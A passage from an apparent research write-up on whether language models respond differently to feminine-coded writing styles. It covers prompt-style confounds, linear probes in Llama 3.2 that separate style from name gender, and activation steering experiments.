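It is less clear that the models treat the style as a sign of gender, since they might simply adapt to the tone of a request. Van Koevering and Field checked whether replies copied properties such as length and readability from the prompt, and found that the prompt's properties explained at most 34% of the variation in the replies. But in the example they print, the request that begins "Let's compose an email together" gets a chatty introduction before the draft, while the direct request gets only the email. Some of the measured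 difference may lie in such introductions rather than in the text the user would send.

Even if the models infer nothing about gender, the effect could put women at a disadvantage on average, because women use these features more often. But how to remove the effect depends on its cause. In the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, linear probes identified the writing style with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%. Both probes were most accurate at the fifth layer, but the researchers think the two signals occupy largely separate directions there. If so, removing a gender direction learned from names would leave most of the model's response to style intact.

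The researchers tried to control the model's style by adding the style direction to its activations. This increased hedging as intended, but the text stayed coherent only within a narrow range of strengths. That suggests the direction also carries information the model needs for writing. They see more promise in training models to write for a document's audience instead of following the tone of the request. The models already seem to do this for politeness, since their replies were about equally polite even though the prompts varied widely in politeness.
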